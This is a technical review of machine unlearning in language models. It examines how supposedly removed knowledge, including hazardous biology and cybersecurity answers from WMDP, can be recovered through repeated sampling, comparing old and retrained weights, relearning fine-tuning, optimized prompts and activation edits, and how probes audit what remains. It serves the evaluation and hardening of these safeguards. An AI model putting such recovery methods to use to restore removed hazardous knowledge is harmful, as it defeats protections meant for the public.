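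However, unlearning that survives quantization may not have removed the answer. If a large change to a few weights blocks the answer, that change would survive rounding just as well as real removal would, and the answer would still be in the rest of the model.

### Asking the same question many times

Someone with only chat access can't round the model's weights or retrain it, but they can ask the same question many times. Most benchmarks check only one answer per question because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token. Chat services usually sample from the token probabilities instead, so the answer can vary. If the model gives the supposedly forgotten answer in 1% of samples, greedy decoding may never produce it, but 128 samples have a 72% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁸) of including it at least once.

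Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this with the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. On TOFU, an answer scores 1 if another model judges that it implies the correct one, and 0 otherwise. These are their results for a small Llama model at the loosest sampling settings:

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
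| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks, because the retrained model in the next row never saw these authors and still answers 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries. Guessing can produce such answers. A model that picks Mara Velden's birth year uniformly from 64 years has an 87% chance of outputting the correct one, 1962, at least once in 128 tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues unintentionally give another example from MUSE, a question about the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666. NPO's greedy answer was gibberish, but one of 64 samples contained the correct number, 669, as did one of the retrained model's samples.

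Scores are therefore more useful when measured relative to the retrained model. With 128 answers, the base model scores 0.264 above the retrained model and NPO scores 0.123 above it, so NPO has closed only about half the gap. With one answer, NPO appears to have closed about two thirds. Repeated sampling finds some information that a single answer misses, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

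RULE-GradDiff, the paper's own method, samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds the most revealing ones to the forget set and trains against them. It works extremely well on the test it trains for. But its score of 0.041 is far below the retrained model's 0.622, so the unlearned model must be avoiding correct answers that a model that never learned the data would often give by chance. This is called over-unlearning.

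A provider can also limit this kind of leak by sampling only from the most likely tokens. On TOFU, drawing more samples hardly increased leakage at the narrowest setting. Restricting sampling doesn't protect weights that anyone can download, though. Similarly, the method in *BLADE* (2026) withstands paraphrased questions, jailbreaks and optimized prompts on TOFU, but does worse once an attacker can fine-tune the model on the forgotten data.

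### Comparing the model before and after

Even retraining from scratch doesn't protect deleted data if an attacker kept the old model. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that the old and retrained models give to each possible next token. Suppose a deleted medical record says "asthma". The old model gives "asthma" 20% and "flu" 40%, and the retrained model gives them 5% and 50%. Both models rate "flu" as more likely, but retraining lowered the probability of "asthma" and raised that of "flu". The attacker multiplies each word's old probability by the ratio of old to new. "Asthma" scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and "flu" scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the attacker picks "asthma".

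The attacker improves the old model's recall by adding the logarithm of that ratio to its scores, the same difference that Cong and colleagues subtract from a model's scores to make it forget.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 on MUSE, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. They gave the attacker the first half of each deleted text and counted how often the attack reproduced the second half exactly. The model fine-tuned without the deleted texts completed 0.4% of them, the model fine-tuned on all the data completed 10.1%, and the two used together completed 22.4%. With the larger Llama 2 7B, which had memorized more to begin with, adding the model fine-tuned without the deleted texts helped less, raising the rate from 38.4% to 43.8%.

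All the information about the deleted texts is in the old model, and the retrained one only supplies a very good reference for what is ordinary. The retrained weights alone can satisfy Deeb and Roger's condition of zero mutual information even though the two models together fail it. Deleting someone's data and publishing the new weights can therefore expose that person to anyone who downloaded the old ones. A service that reveals its model's probabilities creates the same risk if an attacker saved some before the deletion.

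### One suppression in front of many facts

Ten harmless examples can bring back about 400 correct answers about biology, most likely because the unlearning method made one shared change rather than hundreds of separate ones. A model that stores many facts in its earlier layers can lower the probability of all of them by learning a single new response to the subject, such as disturbing its own activations whenever the text looks like hazardous biology. This is a much smaller change than finding and erasing each fact. Retraining on a few of the facts then weakens the shared response, so the others come back too.

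Łucki and colleagues found direct evidence for this in RMU. They compared the activations of the base and unlearned models and calculated one direction for each layer that captured the difference. Removing that direction during the model's computation, without changing any weights, raised accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the base model's. In another test, disabling 0.9% of the weights raised accuracy to 54.0%. NPO resisted both tests better, so it may be less accurate to describe it as a single suppression.

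Image classifiers can fail similarly. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made classifiers forget one of ten kinds of image. With the method SALUN, the network never gave the forgotten label, but a simple classifier trained on its internal features still recognized 93% of those images. Here the suppression was mostly in the last layer. (A network retrained without those images reached 77% on the same test, so only part of the 93% is left over from the original training.)

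Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general account. They examined how a Llama model's activations vary across the forget set and found that a few directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, which many examples share, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, they derive the fraction that retraining reverses along a given direction:

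fraction reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, t is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If c σ² is 0.5, ten steps reverse 99% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, ten steps reverse only 5%, and reversing 99% takes a thousand. By this formula, unlearning along the minor directions only delays recovery, though Xiao and colleagues argue separately that an attacker's training signal along those directions largely averages out.

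Deeb and Roger also tried to build a harder case, where the model would have to suppress facts individually. They taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, while requiring it to keep other birthdays from the same source. The unlearning never changed the first half, so the information was certainly still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. So the attack can work even when the model has to suppress some birthdays and not others. But Deeb and Roger expect it might fail against a method that suppressed each fact in a different part of the model.

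### What held up, and against how much retraining

Xiao and colleagues used their analysis to design a method that works on the minor directions, and ran Deeb and Roger's attack on it. The starting point was MLP Breaking, an existing method that pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values. They combined it with two ways of avoiding the dominant directions. CIR, an earlier technique, removes those directions from each training update, and their own MCU removes them from the quantity that the training minimizes. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the base model scored 57.6%, the results were:

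| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

In the last version, retraining recovered only about a fifth of the base model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing, and the model lost almost none of its general knowledge. Most of this large improvement came from CIR, since MCU alone did little.

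A more drastic approach is to discard the old weights and use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the output probabilities of an existing one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean and treated Korean as the knowledge to forget. They first trained this model to imitate one that had seen only English, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. Their weights were still very different, and when both were retrained on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster. A second imitator, which started from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

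In practice, nobody has the English-only model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. A fresh student still relearned Korean far more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge that leaves no trace in them, though it presumably can pick up knowledge that does. For example, if over-unlearning has made 1962 the teacher's least likely birth year, a student that copies the teacher's probabilities will also rank 1962 last.

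These retraining attacks lasted up to 500 steps and used very small models. Distillation also takes nearly as much computing as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues developed a less demanding version, UNDO, which adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing. It was less convincing on WMDP with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's general knowledge score dropped by almost 5%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the model's original training data.

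The largest attack was on models that had never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering the data for hazardous biology. The stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set, with no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this attack better than any of the alternatives. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

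Even this attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so it doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could do. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information in the prompt. They did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, which a model with a search tool might find for itself. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering defended against more attacks than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

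## How much of the recovered information did the test itself supply?

An attack on an unlearned model always gives the model either training examples or an optimized prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it may have retained the answers, or the attacker may have taught it them. In their critique of unlearning evaluations, Feng and colleagues call the second possibility information injection and argue that it leaves the results of several well-known attacks inconclusive.

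### Training on some questions and testing on others

Their first experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, so its training data can't have included TOFU's invented authors. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors. After they trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. The model had nothing to recover, so the gain must have come from the training.

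Feng and colleagues say the questions concern distinct people, so it should be impossible to learn one answer from another. But there are ten questions per author, and a question about where an author grew up can easily help with one about the language they write in. The claim therefore holds only if each author's questions are either all in the training set or all held out, and the paper doesn't mention such a rule. If the split was random, about 37% of the held-out questions concerned an author who also appeared among the 100 training questions. With 500 training questions, the share would be over 90%.

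The model could also have improved under a clean split, because GPT-4 gave many of the authors it invented similar lives, and Phi-1.5 may have become better at answering with a letter. These gains all come from the test, but each needs a different remedy. An auditor can keep each author's questions on the same side of the split, draw the facts at random, or let the model practise the format on unrelated questions first.

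### Is there room for the answers in a prompt?

A prompt can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues searched for a single string of about 100 tokens that, when placed before WMDP's biology questions, would make an unlearned model answer them. The best string raised the RMU-unlearned model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Feng and colleagues compare how many bits the string can hold with how many bits the answers take. The test has about 1,300 questions with four options each, so each answer takes 2 bits. Getting 55% of the questions right would take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits, which is just enough for those answers.

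This calculation ignores guessing. It would charge 650 bits for a score of 25%, which anyone can get with no information at all. The right quantity is the smallest number of bits per question that lets someone reach a given accuracy, and rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, supplies it. For four equally likely options and an error rate e,

bits per question = 2 − H(e) − e × log₂ 3.

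H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong. The last term is the uncertainty about which of the other three options is right when the answer is wrong. At an error rate of 75%, the formula gives zero, as it should. At 45%, it gives 2 − 0.993 − 0.713, or about 0.29 bits per question, which is about 380 bits for the whole test.

The correction strengthens the objection, because the string can now hold nearly four times as many bits as it needs. The 380-bit figure also assumes that the position of the right answer follows no pattern, but WMDP's biology questions do have patterns. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They also showed three large language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. The formula gives about 190 bits for a score of 46%, but the instruction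 "pick the longest option" takes perhaps 25. A prompt might therefore raise the score substantially without containing any biology.

### Where would the answers have come from?

The prompt has room for the answers, but the search could have supplied only a little information about them. It used 6 of the 1,273 questions, whose answers contain 12 bits. If the attacker tried a thousand strings and kept the one that scored best on the full test, this would add at most 10 more bits. If the string encoded 380 bits of answers, the rest would have to come from another source.

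The recovered information could have come from the unlearned model's weights, in which case the attack found hidden knowledge, or from the base model, which was used to guide the search. The search favours strings that make the unlearned model's internal activations resemble the base model's, and the base model can answer many of the questions. But the search compares the two models only on the six questions. It doesn't run the base model on the other 1,267 or favour a string for containing their answers, so it is hard to see how the string could pick up hundreds of bits about them from the base model.

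An attacker doesn't need the base model either. Łucki and colleagues suggest using an equivalent model, made by fine-tuning the unlearned one until its protections fail. Any information in this guide model would have come from the unlearned weights or from the fine-tuning data, which the auditor can inspect.

To support their objection, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on WMDP's biology test until it overfitted, and used seven questions to optimize a prompt on that copy. They then gave the prompt to the original model, which had never trained on the test, and its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. By the formula above, that rise is worth about 250 bits, while the answers to the seven questions contain 14 bits.

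This time the overfitted copy did contain the missing answers, so they could have come from it. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set. However, nothing in the search favored packing the other 1,266 answers into the prompt, as before, and two other explanations fit at least as well. The original Llama had not undergone unlearning, so the prompt may have brought out biology knowledge it already had. Or the prompt may have encouraged a test-taking habit such as preferring long options, in which case the test did supply the gain, but without supplying any facts. The score of 53.8% is within the range that the three larger models reached without seeing the questions.

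One could distinguish between these explanations by overfitting the copy on randomly chosen answers instead of the correct ones. Neither knowledge of biology nor a preference for long options would help a model match random answers. If the prompt made the original model agree with them much more than 25% of the time, the prompt would have to contain information about them.

### Letters, sentences and other answer formats

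The same optimized prompt can look like a success or a failure depending on how the tester reads the answer. Feng and colleagues got a score of 53.9% when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, but 26.3% when they judged the text of the answer.

The 26.3% score is hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about how answers were scored. Its main text describes grading answers the model wrote freely. Guessing would then score close to zero, so 26.3% would be evidence of real knowledge. But a figure caption suggests that the model's answer was taken to be whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability, in which case guessing would score 25%. A model can also score low on written answers despite having the knowledge, since RMU makes it produce gibberish on hazardous subjects. Łucki and colleagues found that a string could recover most of the multiple-choice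 score without restoring normal conversation.

Fine-tuning attacks produced a similar split between the letter and text scores. They brought the unlearned models' letter score back to about the base model's level, but the text score did not recover in the same way, particularly after NPO.

The format of the training examples also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from full documents, then retrained both on harmless material in each format. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. This seems to be evidence against injection, although they present it as further evidence for it. If the two formats carry the same information, the difference in recovery can't come from the facts in them. More likely, matching examples are better at undoing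 a suppression tied to one format.

They also ran the adversarial compression ratio's search for short prompts on 100 questions from each part of WMDP. They accepted an answer in three ways and compared a base model with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO:

| Format | What counted as correct | Success rate on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | The right letter beats the other three | Both methods slightly below the base model |
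| Option | The right letter beats every other token | Both far below the base model, RMU slightly lower |
| Generate | The model writes out the right answer | RMU below the base model, NPO above it |

Depending on the format, NPO can look almost as good as RMU or worse than no unlearning at all. Even within the last format, the conclusion depends on the statistic. The median compression ratio for biology was 2.50 for the base model, 1.25 for RMU and 1.58 for NPO. By that measure, NPO made the answers harder to extract, even though more of its searches succeeded.

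The first two formats are a poor test of knowledge because the search optimizes a separate prompt for each question, with the right answer as its target. It can use up to five tokens, or about 75 bits, to produce a letter worth 2 bits. A prompt that long could probably push a model that knows no biology towards any letter. In the last format, the search can use 20 tokens, or 300 bits. Even for the base model, no median ratio exceeds 3, the break-even point for a text that takes 5 bits per token to encode.

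Other studies find that the question format matters. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that unlearning a scientific claim looked most effective on true-or-false questions and questions that pair an assertion with a reason, and less effective on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that most tests of hazardous knowledge have been multiple-choice, so there is less evidence for comparing formats in that area.

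If one question format yields answers that the test can't have supplied, the information is in the weights, even if the model scores low in another format. Formats still matter because they differ in how often guessing succeeds and which shortcuts they allow.

### The same attack on a model that never knew

The best reply to the objection is to repeat the whole attack on a control model that never trained on the material. The test must have supplied whatever that model gains. Deeb and Roger did this with their random birthdays. The control model's best score was 31.2%, only about ten more correct answers out of 157 than guessing would give, and the best of several runs will usually be somewhat above chance. The retraining therefore taught the model little or nothing about the other birthdays.

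For real knowledge, Deeb and Roger had to rely on choosing independent facts, because every available model had already learned the material. WMDP, for example, has two nearly identical questions about what a program called "iocupdate" does in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They filtered out duplicates so aggressively that, by their own account, most of the questions they dropped were not really duplicates.

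*BLUR* (2025) keeps the answers out of the retraining data in another way. It uses text written by language models that is only loosely related to the forget set, and checks that none of it answers a test question. Retraining on this text still partly reversed unlearning, and the effect was stronger when the text overlapped more with the unlearned material. This could be because more relevant text is better at undoing suppression, or because it teaches the model a little of that material.

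O'Brien and colleagues could run a real control for hazardous biology because they had trained models from scratch on filtered data. On the full WMDP biology test, the filtered models scored 40% to 41%, compared with 53% for the unfiltered one. A model without the knowledge therefore scores about 40%, rather than the 25% expected from guessing.

They also used these models to check how much an attack can add by itself:

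- Practice with the format added little. Training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised both a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 percentage points.
- Optimized prompts did little to the filtered models, especially when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.
- Optimized changes to the activations were surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but they didn't work when the alternatives were hidden.

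The last result is the clearest case of a test supplying the information it appeared to recover. The models had not learned the material, and the attackers optimized the changes on only 32 other questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack, even though the researchers had already removed 405 questions that all three larger models could answer from the options alone.

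These figures allow a rough check on the earlier attacks on RMU. The base model scored 64.4%. The unlearned model reached 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples and 53.9% with the optimized string. If a similar model without the knowledge would score 40%, fine-tuning recovered about 92% of the difference between that score and the base model's, and the string recovered 57%. But the model in those attacks may be better at exploiting the answer options. If it could reach 55% without the knowledge, fine-tuning would still have recovered 79% of the difference, but the string would have recovered none. The fine-tuning result is therefore still evidence of hidden knowledge in RMU, but the string result is not.

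### Comparing gains when the test teaches openly

When a relearning attack trains on the forget set itself, the control has to go through the same training. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared set of tools and benchmarks, compare the two gains with the ratio

R = (gain of the retrained model) / (gain of the unlearned model),

capped at 1. If relearning raises the retrained model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, R is 0.5, so the training alone can account for about half of the unlearned model's gain.

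R is used here to judge measures of forgetting, not unlearning methods. Across 12 measures on TOFU, R ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. It was 0.48 for ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. How much information the test seems to have supplied therefore depends heavily on how knowledge is measured.

Dorna and colleagues also checked the measures without any attack. They trained 30 models on the forget set's facts in various forms and 30 on similar data without those facts. A good measure should score every model in the first group higher than any in the second. When one model was picked at random from each group, ROUGE ranked the two correctly 79% of the time, so in about one pair in five, the model that had never seen the facts scored higher.

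A ratio of gains can mislead if unlearning has pushed the score too low. Suppose the retrained model rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the unlearned model rises from 0 to 0.4. The final scores are equal, but R is 0.5, which would be read as a sign of hidden knowledge. Xiao and colleagues handle a similar problem by comparing versions of their models that start from nearly the same accuracy, and by looking at accuracy after the attack instead of the rise.

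A test can also underestimate what a model still knows, because damage to the model can hide that knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) put 11 unlearned Llama models through a relearning attack. Two models unlearned with versions of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed before the attack regained little.

Researchers now use such controls for images too. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of what they had supposedly forgotten, and did the same to a generator that had never learned it. On a set of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the control, but results differed greatly on other datasets. Each figure comes from a single attack, so small differences mean little. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, also gives the same amount of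 relearning to unlearned models and models never trained on the data.

The control is reliable only if the right data was left out of its training. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether WMDP's questions depend on the documents that its users are supposed to unlearn. At least one long keyword from the right answer appeared in those documents for only 46% of the cybersecurity questions. The figure for biology was 93%, but many of those matches were coincidences. A model retrained without the documents could therefore still learn many of the answers elsewhere. An auditor who assumed it hadn't would wrongly conclude that the test had supplied them. O'Brien's team avoided much of this problem by filtering broadly, but they needed a computing contract worth $476,000 to train models far smaller than the leading ones.

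### Declaring what the test puts in

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers disclose an injection budget, a fixed limit on how much information an attack may add. They suggest either counting the bits available to the attacker or measuring how much retraining improves answers that it shouldn't affect, and they admit that both methods are rough.

A raw bit count can badly overstate how much an attack supplies about the test's answers, which is the quantity that matters. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model on five scientific abstracts of 250 tokens each. At 3 bits per token, they contain 3,750 bits, about ten times the 380 needed for the biology test. Most of those bits concern the wording and findings of five papers, and they can't settle hundreds of questions about other things. For an optimized prompt, it would help to report its length, the questions used in the search, and any other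 model that guided the search. A never-trained control gives a direct estimate of how much the attack adds.

They also recommend a table of leakage across answer formats, so that nobody can call a model unlearned based on one format. The questions should stay the same across formats, or the table will mix the effect of the format with the difficulty of the questions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) keeps the WMDP questions the same, using a fixed procedure to remove the options and replace the correct letter with the text of the answer. Each format also needs its own score from a never-trained model, since a score of 26% can be strong evidence of leakage in one format and no evidence in another.

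Finally, they recommend using memorization detectors such as the compression ratio as a one-way test. If a detector still finds a training text memorized after unlearning, the unlearning has failed, but if it finds nothing, the result is inconclusive. Even a positive result should count only if the prompt is short enough in bits, or if the same search fails on a never-trained control.

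## Can leftover information be measured inside the network?

An auditor who has a model's weights can search inside the network for traces of the forget set instead of relying on the model's answers. At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which the auditor can record and search.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that hidden states can hold information that never reaches the output. The last layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token, and the token probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving the state in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the output stays the same. A model could therefore encode Mara Velden's birth year along that direction without any effect on the next token. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the information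 in the state:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log₂(1 + N/τ²)

N measures how far apart the hidden states R for different secrets S lie along the direction, and τ² is the variance of the noise along it. If N is 15 times τ², R holds at least 2 bits about S. The information that reaches the output has a separate upper limit, which is zero if moving along the direction shifts all the output scores equally. The theorem shows that a model can hide information this way, but not that unlearning methods cause it to.

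### Two probes that must agree

The usual tool for examining hidden states is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the state as input. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set. On both TOFU and MUSE, the probes could still predict this after every major unlearning method. If half the texts belong to the forget set and a probe has error rate e, the states carry at least 1 − H(e) bits about membership, where H is binary entropy. For an error rate of 10%, that is at least 0.53 bits.

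A single probe doesn't show whether that information was already in the base model. Goel and colleagues therefore run both models on the same text. Let Y be the yes-or-no membership label, B the base model's hidden state and U the unlearned model's. Partial information decomposition divides what B and U together reveal about Y into four parts:

- Unique to B: only the base model's state reveals it. Goel and colleagues call this unlearned knowledge.
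- Unique to U: only the unlearned model's state reveals it.
- Shared: either state reveals it without the other. This is residual knowledge.
- Synergistic: only the two states together reveal it. For example, some feature might have a random sign in each model, but the signs might match for every forget-set text and differ for all the others.

The parts are related to ordinary mutual information by

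I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared
I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

and all four add up to I(Y; B, U). Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. Goel and colleagues define the shared part with two logistic regressions, one on each model's final hidden layer. They train both to predict membership, with a penalty whenever the two give different probabilities for the same text. Then

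residual knowledge = H(Y) − ½ (L_B + L_U),

where L_B and L_U are the average codelengths of the membership label under the two probes. With balanced labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the probes still need 0.59 bits per label, the residual knowledge is 0.41 bits. If the unlearned model's states are pure noise, the probes can agree only by ignoring the text and always predicting 50%, which makes the residual knowledge zero.

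These are the results on TOFU for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, in bits. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained | not given | 0.002 | |

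The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the sum. By the first equation, this sum equals I(Y; B), which depends only on the base model, so it should be the same for every method. Instead, it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89, and the sums for the Gemma and Qwen models vary about as much. The individual figures therefore can't all be accurate, though the ranking may still be right.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether residual knowledge predicts the success of two attacks from Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless examples and removing a direction from the activations. For Llama, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with the success of fine-tuning and 0.45 with the success of removing a direction. Min-K%++, a membership-inference method that uses token probabilities to judge whether a model trained on a text, had correlations of 0.41 and 0.24. Residual knowledge also predicted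 attack success better than Min-K%++ for Gemma and Qwen. This is useful evidence that the score reflects something real, but a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in attack success. Goel and colleagues also ran the attacks only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they presumably didn't include the Llama model in the table.

The same probes can serve as a filter that blocks the answer when both give a high probability that the question belongs to the forget set. This raised the RMU model's score on TOFU's forget quality metric, which measures similarity to the retrained model, from 0.72 to 0.83. But the filter needs the base model's hidden state for every question, so the provider has to keep running the model that still contains the deleted data.

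### What the bits count

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the residual knowledge score can't exceed one bit, whether the forget set is a birth year or a novel. A score of 0.41 bits therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the content is left.

A model that has lost the information can even score higher than one that has kept it. Suppose an unlearning method erases the birth years of all the forgotten authors but leaves the model producing gibberish whenever one of their names comes up. A probe could easily recognize the gibberish state, so the residual knowledge could be close to one bit. Another model might keep every birth year and process forgotten and retained authors in the same way. A probe might find no sign of membership, although the model could recite all the years. Deeb and Roger similarly object that membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data, whereas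 someone trying to prevent misuse needs to know whether the model still has a particular fact.

It is also unclear how the probes distinguish the forget set from other text. In the paper's examples, the other texts are questions about retained authors. The base model was trained on both groups in the same way, so its states may differ mainly because the questions name different authors. A retrained model is given the same names but was trained on only one of the groups, which should make the two easier to tell apart. Its score of 0.002 bits is therefore surprising. Goel and colleagues take this score as confirmation that their measure works, but it would be more convincing if they had shown that the probes can't rely on names.

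### Why RMU scores so well

RMU left the least residual knowledge in every model that Goel and colleagues tested. But when researchers retrain an RMU model on some of the forgotten facts, most of the others come back.

The difference might lie in the data. The model learned TOFU's facts in fine-tuning, and these may be easier to remove than the pretrained facts that most attacks on RMU recovered. But RMU had a high recovery rate on Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, which the model had also learned in fine-tuning, while gradient difference had a much lower rate. Residual knowledge ranks the two methods in the opposite order, with 0.08 bits for RMU and 0.32 for gradient difference.

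The conflict also appears within TOFU itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues unlearned TOFU authors from a Llama model with one billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on a small part of the forget set. They scored the model by the percentage of its answers that implied the correct one. The base model scored 26.7. The table puts their results next to the residual knowledge that Goel and colleagues report for a Llama model of the same size:

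| Method | Residual knowledge | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.24 bits | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| NPO | 0.19 bits | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.18 bits | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| RMU | 0.08 bits | 17.4 | 26.4 |

Relearning must have taught the models something, because gradient difference scored higher than the base model afterward. But it raised NPO's score by only 1.8 points and RMU's by 9, almost to the base model's level. RMU also leaked the most under repeated sampling, scoring 96.7 with 64 answers per question, compared with 84.3 for the base model. So the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts doesn't explain RMU's low residual knowledge.

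A better explanation is that a probe reads activations, while retraining can use anything in the weights. RMU disturbs the activations partway through the network, and this affects the input to every later layer. A probe on the final layer may therefore find little, even if the weights that store the facts are intact. Deeb and Roger give RMU as their example of why linear probes aren't powerful enough to detect information in the weights.

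This doesn't fully explain the low score, though. RMU is designed to treat forget-set text differently from other text, so a probe should detect membership easily. The two logistic regressions may have failed to agree. Residual knowledge is a lower bound, since it counts only what this kind of probe can extract from both models, so a low score can't clear a model. Goel and colleagues consider the lower bound a strength in an audit, because a high score is enough to fail a model.

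Earlier work found that linear probes recovered little from RMU, but more powerful probes recovered substantially more from its hidden states than from those of SimNPO or NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues built these probes by training a new output layer at each layer of the model to write out the forgotten answers, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. RMU nevertheless had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO.

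However, these probes can add information of their own. An output layer for a model of this size has more than 100 million weights, and here it was trained on answers from the forget set. On TOFU, a random split would also put questions about nearly all 20 forgotten authors on both sides of the split. The layer-by-layer comparison includes the base model but not a retrained one, so it can't show how much of the recovered text the probes learned during their own training.

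### What probes find in models that never learned

In the image classifiers that Gao and colleagues studied, a probe correctly classified most images of a forgotten class even after the network was retrained without it. General features, such as wings or wheels, are often enough to separate a class the network was not trained on. When one of 100 classes was left out, a probe on the retrained network correctly classified 85% of that class's images, compared with 75% for the base model and 79% after unlearning with random labels. Probe accuracy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the retrained network held the most information about the class.

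When there are only ten classes, a simpler test than a linear probe shows a wider gap between the unlearned and retrained networks. It assigns each image to the class whose average features are closest, without training a classifier. After unlearning with random labels, this test recognized 80% of the images in the forgotten class, compared with 47% for the retrained network. A linear probe recognized 92% and 77%, respectively.

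Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining separation to what they call feature-classifier misalignment. In a well-trained classifier, the last layer has one weight vector per class, which points towards the average features of that class. Unlearning turns the forgotten class's vector away from that average, but the features of the class's images still form a tight cluster. They therefore propose tying each vector to its class average throughout unlearning, so that the network has to break up the cluster. With one unlearning method, this reduced the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class to 31% and barely affected the other classes. Gao and colleagues consider accuracy so far below the retrained network's 77% a success, but it is over-unlearning if the goal is to match the retrained network.

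In language models, a probe can separate a memorized passage from another text just by recognizing the words. To avoid this, Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, pair memorized texts, such as the MIT software licence, with paraphrases in the same style. They train a probe on all the pairs but one and test it on the remaining pair. They repeat the procedure with two sets of paraphrases that the model hasn't memorized and subtract the probe's accuracy there from its accuracy on the original pairs.

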